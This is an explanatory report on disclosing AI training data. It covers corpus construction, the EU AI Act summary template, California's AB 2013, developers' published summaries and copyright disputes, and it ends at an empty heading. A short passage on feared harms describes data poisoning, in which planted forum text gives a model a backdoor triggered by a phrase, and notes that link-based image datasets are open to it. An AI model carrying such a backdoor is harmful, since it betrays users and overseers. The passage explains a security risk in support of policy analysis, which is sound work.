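# Disclosing AI training data: transparency against security and hazard concerns

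## What training data is and what can be disclosed about it

Training data is the material used to make an AI model, such as web pages, books, computer code, images, recordings and conversations. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, starts as random numbers, which its developer adjusts over trillions of words until the model predicts well what comes next in a text. What the model can do afterwards depends heavily on those words. The training corpus is all the data a developer uses on a model, from first training to final tuning. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and European Union law calls this organisation the "provider".

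Most developers publish little about their training data. Copyright holders, researchers and regulators want to know more, but developers and some security researchers argue that disclosure can help competitors, attackers or people looking for dangerous material. Part of the difficulty is that "disclosing the training data" can mean anything from posting a paragraph on a website to releasing several trillion words for download, and the options in between depend on what records a developer has.

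### How developers build a corpus

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, is among the best documented cases. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe each step with counts, and they also released the data and code. For closed commercial models, there is the public summary, a short description of training content required by Article 53(1)(d) of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets a common minimum for it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, are each under ten pages long.

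The open web supplies most of the raw text. A crawler, a program that visits pages and saves copies, can log the address and date of every page as it goes, which leaves a record if somebody keeps it. Site owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask crawlers to stay away. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a fully open Swiss model family, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) apply these requests retroactively, so if an owner opts out this year, they also drop earlier copies of the page. They can do this only where the page address survives. Some image datasets keep only the address of the server that hosts the picture, and the team notes that it cannot check those for opt-outs.

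Developers also use public datasets that other people have collected and cleaned. These are naturally recorded by name, version and licence, but datasets with different names can overlap, since many descend from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. In *MobileLLM-R2* (2026), a report on small language models, three of the sources came from Common Crawl and two contained the same kind of scientific papers. Removing duplicates cut 11.6% of all tokens (words or pieces of words). Licences on bundled collections also need checking. Xu and colleagues went through the component sources of their medical collections one by one instead of relying on the bundle's licence.

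Contracts document licensed data well, but they are often confidential. OpenAI mentions partnerships that may include access to non-public archives but does not name the partners. User data comes from a developer's own products. OpenAI may train on conversations in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, subject to users' settings, and Anthropic uses chats from people who allow it or who send feedback. Developers have detailed records of this data, but publishing them would expose the users.

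Synthetic data is training data that an AI model generates. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated data for GPT-6 Astra. Training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model is called distillation. For such data, it is useful to record which model generated it and what instructions that model received. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, count synthetic data as open only when the developer publishes both the data and a description of how it was generated.

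Filtering then removes most of what the crawlers collected. The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion web documents and discarded 84.6% of them, leaving 38.8 billion. The discarded pages were on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, too short or too long, full of symbols or repetition, or not in English. For academic PDFs, the team added a filter for personal information, based on whether a type of document is meant for the public. A conference paper with names and employers could stay, but a bank statement with the same details had to be removed. A developer could disclose the filter code, the thresholds and, if it logged them, the rejected items.

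Removing duplicates reduced the Olmo web data from 38.8 billion documents to 9.7 billion. The first pass compared hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. Identical files have the same hash, and any change to a file gives a different one. Two thirds of the documents were exact copies. A second pass looked for near-copies, such as one article under two different page headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version. A third pass cut long passages that recurred across the collection. Even a full release can omit details of this process. *SwaFlow* (2026), a study that reused the Olmo corpus, found passages marked for removal but no statement of how to remove them. It left them in, which affected 14.3% of documents, so its training corpus differed slightly from the original.

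Developers then decide how much of each source in the remaining pool to train on. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different blends, measured how well each did on a range of tasks, and used the results to predict the best blend. The pool held about 9 trillion tokens and the final mix about 6 trillion. Maths pages grew from 34 billion tokens in the pool to 152 billion in the mix through repetition, while general web text shrank by nearly half. The best pages could appear up to seven times. Of the 9.67 billion web documents in the pool, 3.15 billion reached the mix, roughly one in eighty of those the team started with. The blend can be recorded as a few hundred proportions, but working them out takes a lot of computation.

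Pretraining, the first stage of training, uses that mix. Later stages use far less data, which developers choose more carefully. Olmo 3 went through a second stage of 100 billion tokens, more than half of them synthetic, and was then tuned on example conversations, pairs of better and worse answers, and problems where training rewards a correct solution. OpenAI worked with experienced professionals to create examples of real office work. A disclosure that covers only pretraining leaves out the data used in these later stages.

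### One novel and five levels of disclosure

A hypothetical 120,000-word novel, *The Ferry Clerk*, published by a small press in 2015, could have entered a corpus through a pirate copy on a file-sharing site, a licence from the press, a printed copy that the developer bought and scanned, or a reader who pasted a chapter into a chatbot. What happened next would depend on the pipeline. *MobileLLM-R2* keeps documents of 50 to 100,000 words, so its filter would remove the complete novel but keep single chapters from a fan site. If five sites carried the same chapter, the Olmo method would keep only the latest copy, and the remaining record would identify only that site. The chapter might then be in the pool but never reach the mix. If asked whether the novel is in its data, the developer could truthfully answer yes for the pool and no for the mix.

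*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosures by what the developer hands over. The first level is documentation about the data and the second is access to the data itself, and each has subdivisions.

| Level | What the developer hands over | What the novelist might learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1a. Description of the data | Size, kinds of source, cleaning steps, presence of copyrighted or personal material | The corpus includes books |
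| 1b. Description of the supply chain | How, when and from whom the data came; licences, vendors, the workers who labelled it | The developer scanned printed books and has no licence from her publisher |
| 2a. Membership queries | A yes or no for any document she submits | *The Ferry Clerk* is in the corpus |
| 2b. Access to a part | A sample, or one of the component datasets | Her book is, or is not, in the sample |
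| 2c. Access to the whole | Every item used at one or more stages of training | Which chapters are there, from which site, in how many copies |

The public summaries consist mostly of description, with some information on supply. OpenAI discloses that GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, and that Common Crawl was among the public datasets. The Commission's template also includes a domain list for naming the websites from which the most content was scraped. OpenAI listed kinds of site there, such as patent repositories and document-sharing services, instead of domains. Anthropic states that a portion of its corpus comes from "acquired physical texts" but gives no titles, so our novelist could conclude that her book might be there.

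A membership query is a yes-or-no question about whether a particular work or document is in a training corpus. For exact text, it can be simple to answer. *OLMoTrace*, a search tool for earlier Olmo models, finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its full training data while the user waits. According to *OLMoTrace* (2025), the method would work for any model whose operator has the full corpus. A long, distinctive passage is easy to look up, but a common sentence appears in many documents, and a search for identical strings misses translations, paraphrases and copies full of scanning errors. A model's output doesn't settle the question either. Shen and colleagues point to research in which language models produced a passage verbatim by combining fragments, although none of the word sequences used to test for a match were in the training data.

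Alongside the full Olmo mix, the team released a sample of about 157 billion tokens for experiments that use less compute. The sample contains roughly one document in 37, so if the novelist searched only the sample and found nothing, she would learn very little about the full mix.

Full access usually means a download, but some developers instead publish a list of links to the data, for legal reasons or for lack of storage. Zingg and colleagues accept such a list as open data if others can largely rebuild the pool from it, but they consider it a weaker form because the content behind a link can change or vanish. A manifest, which is an itemised list of everything in a training corpus, does not fit neatly on the scale. Like a description, it is a document about the data, but if its entries are specific enough, it can be used to answer a membership query.

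### Who wants to know, and what for

The public mostly wants to choose between products, for instance to avoid one trained on personal data. A description of the training data can serve that purpose if people can understand it. Someone who wants to know whether a model's corpus contains their name needs a membership query.

Rightsholders, the people and companies that own copyright or a related right in a work, ask about that specific work. The author of *The Ferry Clerk* cannot act on a statement that a corpus contains copyrighted books, because it doesn't show whether hers is among them. This is why Shen and colleagues match copyright protection with membership queries. Licence information also matters to her, since a developer may have trained on the book with her publisher's agreement.

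Regulators and courts, by contrast, must check whether a developer's statements are true, which can require the data itself or at least the code that processed it. They can do this without the data being public. A developer can open its records to an agency under a confidentiality agreement, and a US court has already allowed copyright owners to inspect developers' training data.

Researchers study a training corpus to learn about the data itself and to understand the model trained on it. They need a large random sample of the corpus, or all of it, to judge whether it represents a population fairly. To find out whether a model scored well on a test because it had trained on the questions, they need to search the corpus for those questions. The *MobileLLM-R2* team searched its own data and removed 2.3 million documents that shared thirteen consecutive words or word pieces with a test item.

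### Three feared harms

The first worry is that a competitor who learns which data a developer used, and in what proportions, could build a similar model without paying for the same experiments. Developers often claim this knowledge as a trade secret, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect.

Data poisoning means planting material in a training corpus so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker might post text on a forum so that a model trained on it gives harmful answers whenever a certain phrase appears, a hidden behaviour known as a backdoor. Outside attackers usually do not know whether or when a developer will collect what they post, and the concern is that disclosure would reduce that uncertainty.

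Large crawls can accidentally pick up hazardous material, meaning content that is illegal to hold or that would help someone cause serious harm, such as child abuse images or weapons knowledge. Publishing a corpus, or a list of its sources, might lead people to this material.

A disclosure can matter for one of these harms and hardly at all for another. If a developer published its mixing proportions, rivals would get the result of many training runs without doing them, but the figures contain no web addresses, so they would not lead anyone to an illegal image or show an attacker where to plant text. A public image dataset distributed as links is vulnerable to poisoning, because whoever gains control of a linked site can replace the picture before the next developer collects it. Rivals can already download the dataset, though, and if the pictures are ordinary ones, it contains nothing hazardous.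 A log of the addresses that a filter rejected for child abuse images could help people find illegal material. It would tell rivals little about how to build a corpus, and it would not help an attacker poison the corpus because the pages it lists were left out.

Several proposals therefore match the disclosure to its recipient. Tiered access gives audiences different amounts of detail under different conditions. For example, everyone might get a description of the data, while a regulator gets the data itself. Under escrow, a developer deposits data or a manifest with a trusted third party, which releases or searches it only on agreed conditions. A hashed manifest lists hashes of the items instead of the items themselves, so the novelist could look for a file she already has without reading anybody else's.

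## What EU and California law require developers to publish

The European Union and California both require developers to publish a description of their training data, but not to release the data or answer membership queries from the public. Both laws are therefore at the first level of Shen and colleagues' scale. They differ in what developers must describe and how precisely.

### The EU template

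Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the model's training content, even if the provider gives the model away under an open licence. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, can handle many different tasks. According to Recital 107 in the Act's preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should help copyright holders and others with a legitimate interest to enforce their rights, while taking account of trade secrets and confidential business information.

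The EU AI Act does not specify how much detail developers must publish about their training data. The European Commission set the level in a mandatory template, published on 24 July 2025 after a consultation that received more than 430 responses. The template covers data used at every stage of training, from pretraining to final tuning. It excludes documents that a model only retrieves while answering a user, unless the model is also trained on them.

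In the first part of the template, the developer identifies itself and the model, gives the date it last collected data, describes the languages in the corpus, and ticks one of three size bands for each type of content. The bands for text are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The Olmo 3 pretraining mix, at about 6 trillion tokens, would fall in the same band as a corpus several thousand times smaller. Open Future, a think tank that had proposed its own blueprint for the template, wanted exact figures for size and composition. Its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* credits the Commission with adopting the think tank's categories of data sources but argues that much of the detail was lost.

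The second part covers sources, and in it a developer must name and link to every large public dataset it trained on. "Large" means more than 3% of all the public data of the same type in the corpus. If a developer trained on 5 trillion tokens of public text, it must name any dataset that contributed more than 150 billion. It measures each dataset after filtering and may not split one to get under the threshold. At most 33 datasets of each type can exceed 3%, and a general description is enough for smaller ones. Common Crawl counts as a public dataset, so a developer that gets its web pages from there must name Common Crawl but not the websites in it.

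For data under a commercial licence, the developer only has to confirm that it has such agreements and tick the types of content they cover. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the agreements because they signed them. The press that published *The Ferry Clerk* would know, but the novelist would depend on the press to tell her. The developer must name private datasets from other suppliers, such as data brokers, only if the datasets are already publicly known. Otherwise, it describes their contents in general terms.

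The rules for user data are also light. The developer states whether it trained on conversations with its models or on data from its other services, and describes those services. For synthetic data, it names the models that generated the material if they are on the market. If it used an unreleased model, it must describe that model and, in some cases, the model's own training data. Without this rule, a developer could train a private model on material it did not want to disclose, generate new text with it, and report only the synthetic text. A final category covers everything else, such as books the developer scanned itself.

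The third part covers data processing. EU copyright law permits text and data mining (the automated copying and analysis of works) unless the rightsholder opts out, and the developer must describe how it respected these opt-outs. It must also describe in general terms how it kept illegal content out of the corpus, for example with keyword lists or classifiers (models that sort content into categories). It does not have to explain how it selected data to make the model more capable.

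### A domain list for two million websites

The most specific item in the template is the domain list, which covers websites that the developer scraped itself or had others scrape for it. A large developer that trained on text, images and video from 2 million domains must list the top 10% of all the domain names, ranked by the size of the content scraped, or 200,000 names. A small or medium-sized firm lists the top 5% or 1,000 names, whichever is lower, so with the same crawl it would list 1,000 names rather than 100,000. The 5% rule shortens the list only for firms that scrape fewer than 20,000 domains.

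The 10% is a share of the domain names, not of the content. Since large websites supply a disproportionate part of most crawls, the 200,000 listed domains would probably account for most of the material. The other 1.8 million would stay unnamed, and a small press's website could easily be among them. The notice only recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they scraped a site that is not on the list. The list also identifies sites only at the level of "example.com", so if a fan had posted chapters of *The Ferry Clerk* on a blogging service, it could show the service but not the blog.

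Two weeks after the Commission published the template, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion*, reported that the counting rule was unclear. Developers did not know whether to rank domains separately for each type of content or all together, or how to measure the size of the content. The ranking should be representative across types of content, according to the template, but the template gives no method.

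In the example, suppose that 1.9 million of the domains supplied text, 600,000 supplied images and 20,000 supplied video, with many supplying more than one type. Separate rankings would produce 190,000, 60,000 and 2,000 names, which would merge into a list of between 190,000 and 252,000, depending on the overlap. A single ranking gives 200,000, so the length hardly changes, but the names can change a great deal. An hour of compressed video takes up roughly a gigabyte, while the text of a 120,000-word novel takes up less than a megabyte. If the developer ranked all the domains together by bytes, one hour of video would count for more than a thousand novels, and video and image hosts would push literary sites down the list, which separate rankings would prevent.

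A source's size also depends on when the developer measures it. For public datasets, the template specifies the size after filtering. For websites, it refers to the size of the content scraped, although it covers only domains whose content the developer then trained on. The Olmo team's filters and duplicate removal left about one web document in 26, so a site with thousands of near-identical pages could rank much higher by content scraped than by content used in training. A developer that wants to name few sensitive sites can choose whichever reading suits it, and Bertuzzi warned that the vague wording could encourage firms to limit disclosure.

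### What the template leaves out, and why

The template does not require developers to disclose the exact mix of data sources. They report only size bands for all sources combined, so readers cannot tell whether Common Crawl supplied a tenth of the text or nine tenths. Developers also do not have to describe precisely how they curate data. In its notice, the Commission treats this information as commercially sensitive and requires more specific details only where people need them to exercise their rights under EU law.

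The summary omits individual works for a different reason. The notice argues that listing them would go beyond what the Act requires, because the Act calls for a "summary" and the recital rules out technical detail. The novelist can therefore learn from the summary that a developer scraped a certain website, if the site is large enough, but not whether *The Ferry Clerk* was on it. Developers may add such information voluntarily.

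The notice's section on balancing interests deals only with trade secrets and confidential business information. The notice, the template and Recital 107 contain no security or hazard ground for withholding information. A developer that feared its domain list would show attackers where to plant poisoned text would have no provision to cite for leaving names out. It could still argue that the list is a trade secret, but the Commission had already taken trade secrets into account when it settled on a list of the top domains.

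The template covers illegal content because of concern that the model might reproduce it and spread it at scale. The Commission does not discuss whether disclosure could lead people to such content in the training data, but the template does not require the disclosures most likely to do so. Developers describe their filters only in general terms, and the domain list leaves out sites whose content they rejected entirely. A site that supplied both ordinary pages and undetected illegal ones could still appear on the list.

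### Dates and fines

The obligation began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the EU market before the obligation began. They may omit information about these older models that they cannot recover without a disproportionate burden, but they must state and justify the gaps. A new model's summary must be public by the day the model goes on the market. If the developer later trains the model on more data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.

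The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but it does not check work by work what the corpus contained.

### California's twelve topics

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers systems released since 1 January 2022. Under Public.law's *Civil Code section 3111*, a developer must post documentation on its website before making a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, available to Californians, whether or not they pay. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the statute defines training to include testing, validating and fine-tuning, so it also covers data that developers use only to check a model. The EU template has no section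 for test data.

The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers twelve topics. The table lists each topic beside the closest item in the EU template.

| California topic | Closest item in the EU template |
|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Names of large public datasets; domain list; no names of licensors |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | None, apart from the purpose of the developer's crawlers |
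| 3. Number of data points | One of three size bands for each type of content |
| 4. Types of data points | General description of the types of content |
| 5. Whether the data includes material under copyright, trademark or patent, or is all in the public domain | No direct question; developers may mention copyright when describing smaller datasets |
| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | Yes or no for commercial licences |
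| 7. Whether the data includes personal information | Section on user data; no general question |
| 8. Whether it includes aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers | None |
| 9. Cleaning, processing or other changes, and their purpose | Only respect for opt-outs and removal of illegal content |
| 10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues | Crawling period and latest collection date |
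| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | None |
| 12. Whether the developer used synthetic data | Yes or no, with the names of released models that generated it |

California's law therefore covers a wider range of questions, and it requires a direct answer on copyright that the EU template does not. But developers can answer many of the questions in a sentence, and the statute has nothing as specific as the EU's domain list or its 3% threshold for naming datasets. *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, notes that the law does not clearly define "high-level summary" and specifies no penalties or enforcement agency. The law also has no exemption for trade secrets, which became an issue when xAI, the developer of the Grok models, challenged it in *xAI v. Bonta*.

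AB 2013, as reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, exempts developers from publishing documentation for three kinds of system. The first is a system whose sole purpose is to help ensure "security and integrity", a term from California privacy law that covers, for example, the detection of cyberattacks and fraud. The second is a system whose sole purpose is to operate aircraft in US national airspace. The third is a system developed for national security, military or defence purposes and available only to a federal entity.

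All three exemptions depend on the system's purpose and, for defence, on who can use it, rather than on the training data. A tool that only detects network intrusions would be exempt even if its developer had trained it on harmless public logs. A general chatbot would not be exempt even if its corpus included instructions for making a nerve agent, and its developer would have no special ground for leaving that dataset's source out of the summary. The law also does not require developers to disclose whether a corpus contains hazardous material. A critic of the statute, in Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, considers this a defect. The critic would rather developers report whether their datasets contain child abuse images and biological weapons information, and how they filtered them, than the dates when they first used each dataset.

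### What developers have published

Developers were slow to comply with the EU rules while nobody could enforce them. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the obligation began, and Google launched Gemini 3 in November 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* noted at the time that both companies described the training data only briefly in the documents accompanying the models.

The first systematic check, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, January 2026), broke the template down into 242 metrics, such as whether the developer gives its name and whether it gives contact details. Each metric belongs to one of six qualities. Clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness make up a transparency score, while accessibility and comprehension make up a usefulness score. One evaluator marked each metric as 0, 0.5 or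 1, and a colleague verified the marks. More important metrics were given more weight.

By 12 January 2026, the team had found five documents to assess, none of them from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. Four were public summaries. The fifth was a file Microsoft published with its Phi-4 model. The file resembled the template but was not titled a public summary.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
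|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% | 97.1% |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% | 71.1% |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% | 94.7% |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% | 86.0% |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% | 24.5% |

Microsoft scored badly partly because it left out required sections, including the one on user data. It answered a question about public data by saying that it follows the laws on personal information. The four other scores show that small organisations with few resources could fill in the template properly, but these organisations had an easier task than a large commercial developer. Bria trained only on licensed data, and the template requires very little information about such data. It also scored 100% on the section for scraped websites because it had not scraped any. A high score therefore shows that a developer completed the form well, but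 an outsider may still learn little about the corpus. The scoring weights also reflect the team's own judgement, which it had not yet tested with rightsholders or regulators.

The large developers followed as enforcement approached. By mid-July 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had each published at least one summary on the template, according to Maynard, who compiles the summaries in a dataset. Anthropic, Mistral and xAI had not. Anthropic's summary for Claude Opus 5 is dated 23 July. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers. It covers an older model than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already reported on.

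AI Accountability Lab, Blankvoort and Pandit's research group at Trinity College Dublin, has continued the count. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported average grades of C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. The summaries were hard to find, and most developers that used Common Crawl did not state which version, although each version contains different pages. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, including new ones from the Chinese developers ByteDance, DeepSeek and Tencent. Fully open models still get the best grades. Apertus has an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, while GPT-6 Astra has a C+ and a D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C.

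The group also lists 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it found none, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. This count is a preliminary estimate. OpenAI has published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. It may not need a second one if Sol derives from Luna, but outsiders do not know whether it does.

The EU summaries of three of the best-known developers are directly comparable. *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), from SpacexAI (formerly xAI), also covers Grok 4.6, a fine-tuned version.

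| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | SpacexAI, Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of text and image data | Top band for both | Top band for both | Top band for both |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl; unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | None named |
| Domain list | Kinds of site | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com and .org | Kinds of site, and the social network X |
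| Crawling period | March 2013 to May 2026 | March 2024 to July 2026 | January 2024 to June 2026 |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex | Chats and coding sessions | Conversations with Grok; for 4.6, work sessions in the coding tool Cursor |
| Models that generated synthetic data | GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and unnamed others | Types of model, no names | Grok 4.3 and unnamed others |

The size bands do not distinguish the three models. The summaries are more useful on sources a reader might not have guessed, such as the Cursor sessions. Some answers are hard to interpret. OpenAI gives, without explanation, a crawling period that starts more than two years before the company's founding in December 2015. When asked whether it had made commercial licensing agreements, it ticked neither yes nor no but added its own box marked "Other".

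None of the three gives a proper domain list. In August, the AI Accountability Lab found that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled, though some, like the Swiss AI Initiative, had no crawler of their own. Developers' one argument for listing kinds of site instead is that the notice describes the list as a summary "in a summarised narrative form". But the template's instructions call for a list of domain names, suggest a downloadable file, and set the 10% cut-off, which would make no sense for a paragraph about "educational repositories". In its answers to common questions, the Commission also promises rightsholders a list of the top 10% of domains. The developers' reading of the text is weak, but the AI Office will decide whether to accept it. The Commission has already sent leading developers its first requests for information, including on copyright, according to Euractiv's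 *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* (2026).

The California statements contain less than the EU summary. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes the company's systems as a group, while the EU summary covers a single model. It lists publicly available data, data from partners, material from users, human trainers and researchers, and synthetic data, and it gives the size as trillions of tokens. The law firm Goodwin (2026) notes that this short statement touches on all twelve topics and that Anthropic's is more structured. Both are general, and PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) observed that the two companies kept close to the law's phrase "high-level summary" and gave no details of particular datasets they regard as competitively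 sensitive.

OpenAI's EU summary goes further by naming its crawler, the dates of the crawl and the models that generated its synthetic data. A site owner can use the crawler's name to block it through robots.txt, which is perhaps the most practical use a rightsholder can make of any of these documents. Blocking affects only future crawls, so it doesn't remove a chapter of *The Ferry Clerk* that is already in a corpus.

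## Why copyright holders say a summary is not enough

Copyright allows the novelist who wrote *The Ferry Clerk* to refuse a use of her book, charge for it or sue over it. She can't do any of this if she doesn't know about the use, and rightsholders say the public summary leaves most authors in that position. Adami's *Vote transpartisan de la proposition de loi IA au Sénat* (2026), a statement from a French society that represents performers, calls what AI companies have done the looting of protected works. *De la « petite loi » à la grande ambition* (2026), an editorial in a French law journal, argues that if nobody can see what a corpus contains, authors lose their right to a legal remedy and their property right has little substance left.

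While the Commission was drafting its template, rightsholders' main demand, shared by campaign groups, was that developers disclose every work they use to train and test a model, according to slides in the European AI Office's *Template for summary of training data* (2025). Developers opposed naming works or web addresses and warned that too much detail could create security vulnerabilities. The AI Office's answer was to "disclose the ingredients but not the secret recipe". For an author, though, the ingredients are individual works, and the template names something closer to their sources.

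### Following one claim

Suppose a chatbot discusses the plot of *The Ferry Clerk* in such detail that the novelist suspects the developer trained on her book. The conversation proves little, since the details could have come from reviews and reading-group notes. She checks the public summary of the training data and finds a proper domain list that includes her publisher's website. But that site has only a blurb and perhaps a sample chapter, so any full text the developer used more likely came from somewhere else.

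The list would not identify a fan's blog hosted by a larger service, or a printed copy that the developer bought and scanned, which has no domain. If the developer scraped a pirate library page by page, the library might appear on the list. The novelist could then get a real clue by checking whether the library holds her book. But developers can also download pirated books as one large file, and if they report that file as a public dataset, the 3% threshold applies. Books3, a collection of about 197,000 pirated books, would come to roughly 31 billion tokens if every book were as long as hers. That is about 0.6% of 5 trillion tokens of public text, so a developer that used that much could cover Books3 with a general description.

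Knowing that the book is in the corpus would still not be enough for a claim in the EU. The text and data mining exception covers works without an opt-out if they are "lawfully accessible". To show that the developer broke the law, the novelist needs to know where the developer's copy came from, because a pirate copy raises the question of lawful access. She also needs to know when the developer made it, because an opt-out her publisher posted in 2022 is unlikely to help against a copy from 2019. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling period of thirteen years. An opt-out on the publisher's site also does not cover the fan's blog, where someone else controls the robots.txt file.

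The date of copying can decide a case. *Text and data mining for AI training*, a commentary by the law firm Hannes Snellman, describes a German appeal in which the court held that machines must be able to interpret an opt-out, not merely detect it. The claimant lost that point because he could not show that his opt-out met this standard in 2021, the year of the copying. A rightsholder who does not know when a work was copied cannot tell which year's technology the opt-out should be judged against.

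The same problem arises earlier, in licensing negotiations. A publisher does not know whether it is selling a developer access to a book or charging for one the developer has already used, and only the developer can tell it.

### Like Company v Google

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice contains a gap of this kind. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google in Budapest. It claimed that Google had trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, explains that the claim rests on a separate right that EU law gives press publishers over the online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles. The Hungarian court put four questions to the Court of Justice, two of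 them about training.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, recommended on 3 November 2026 that the judges decline to answer the two questions about training. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) states that nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, which makes those questions hypothetical.

Like Company's main exhibit shows how little a publisher can learn about training data from a model's output. In July 2023, one of its sites reported that a singer called Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. A user later asked Gemini to summarise the article. According to Rijo, Gemini described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and reported criticism of the plan. None of that was in the article, and a pool that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.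 The user's question mentioned the singer, the dolphins and the lake, so a model that had never processed the article could have made up the rest.

Szpunar took a different view of retrieval, in which the chatbot fetches web pages while answering, and accepted that Gemini presumably used the articles. Publishers can investigate retrieval more easily, because they can ask the chatbot about a page they have just published and compare the answer with it. They cannot use this test to find out whether a developer copied something years ago.

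But the case is an imperfect example of the evidence gap. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the opinion, gives a second reason for rejecting the training questions, which is that training a model is not an "online use" of a press publication, so the right that Like Company relied on would not cover it. Full disclosure would have removed only the first obstacle. The referral was also weak. The European Copyright Society, a group of legal scholars, called it "factually murky", and João Pedro Quintais, a member of the group that drafted the society's comment, writes in Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) that it is poorly drafted.

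The opinion does not bind the court, which will rule later, and two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending. If the judges follow Szpunar on the evidence, publishers will need some proof of training before they can get a ruling on whether it was legal. The domain list could supply that proof for a large news site, but probably not for a local portal about a lake.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

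A group of American authors learned what a developer had copied only by suing it. In August 2024, the novelist Andrea Bartz and the non-fiction writers Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson brought a class action against Anthropic in a federal court in California. They could start from Anthropic's published disclosure that it had used the Pile, a public collection of text that included Books3.

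Much more came out in discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Judge William Alsup's June 2025 ruling records that an Anthropic co-founder downloaded at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis in 2021, and that the company took at least two million more from Pirate Library Mirror in 2022. Anthropic later bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages.

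Judge Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without permission. Verfassungsblog (2025), a German legal site, counted two US lower courts that had by then ruled for fair use in training. Alsup also ruled that it was fair use for Anthropic to scan books it had paid for, but not to build a permanent library from pirated copies. He sent that last part of the case to trial, so the authors' remaining claim depended on where Anthropic's copies had come from.

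The judge then certified a class for the two large pirate libraries, whose catalogues could be used to identify their books. He refused to certify one for Books3, which had poorer records. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,000 each, and to destroy the pirated files. Authors could search a list for their titles, which amounted to a membership query on the two pirate libraries.

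The settlement covered only books that had a standard identifying number and were registered with the US Copyright Office within set time limits. A small press outside the United States might never have registered *The Ferry Clerk*, and the author would then have received nothing even if her novel was among the seven million copies. The list covered what Anthropic had downloaded, but the company trained on selections from its library, so a match did not show that any model had trained on the book.

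*Bartz* supports the rightsholders' claim that a general description hides what matters most to them, since "books" would have accurately described all three sources. It also suggests that a membership query is not enough, because a yes would have confirmed that Bartz's novel was in the corpus but not that the copy was pirated, which she needed to know under Alsup's ruling. This information would be harder to get through litigation in Europe, where most courts order far less disclosure between the parties than American courts do.

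### Three gaps in disclosure law

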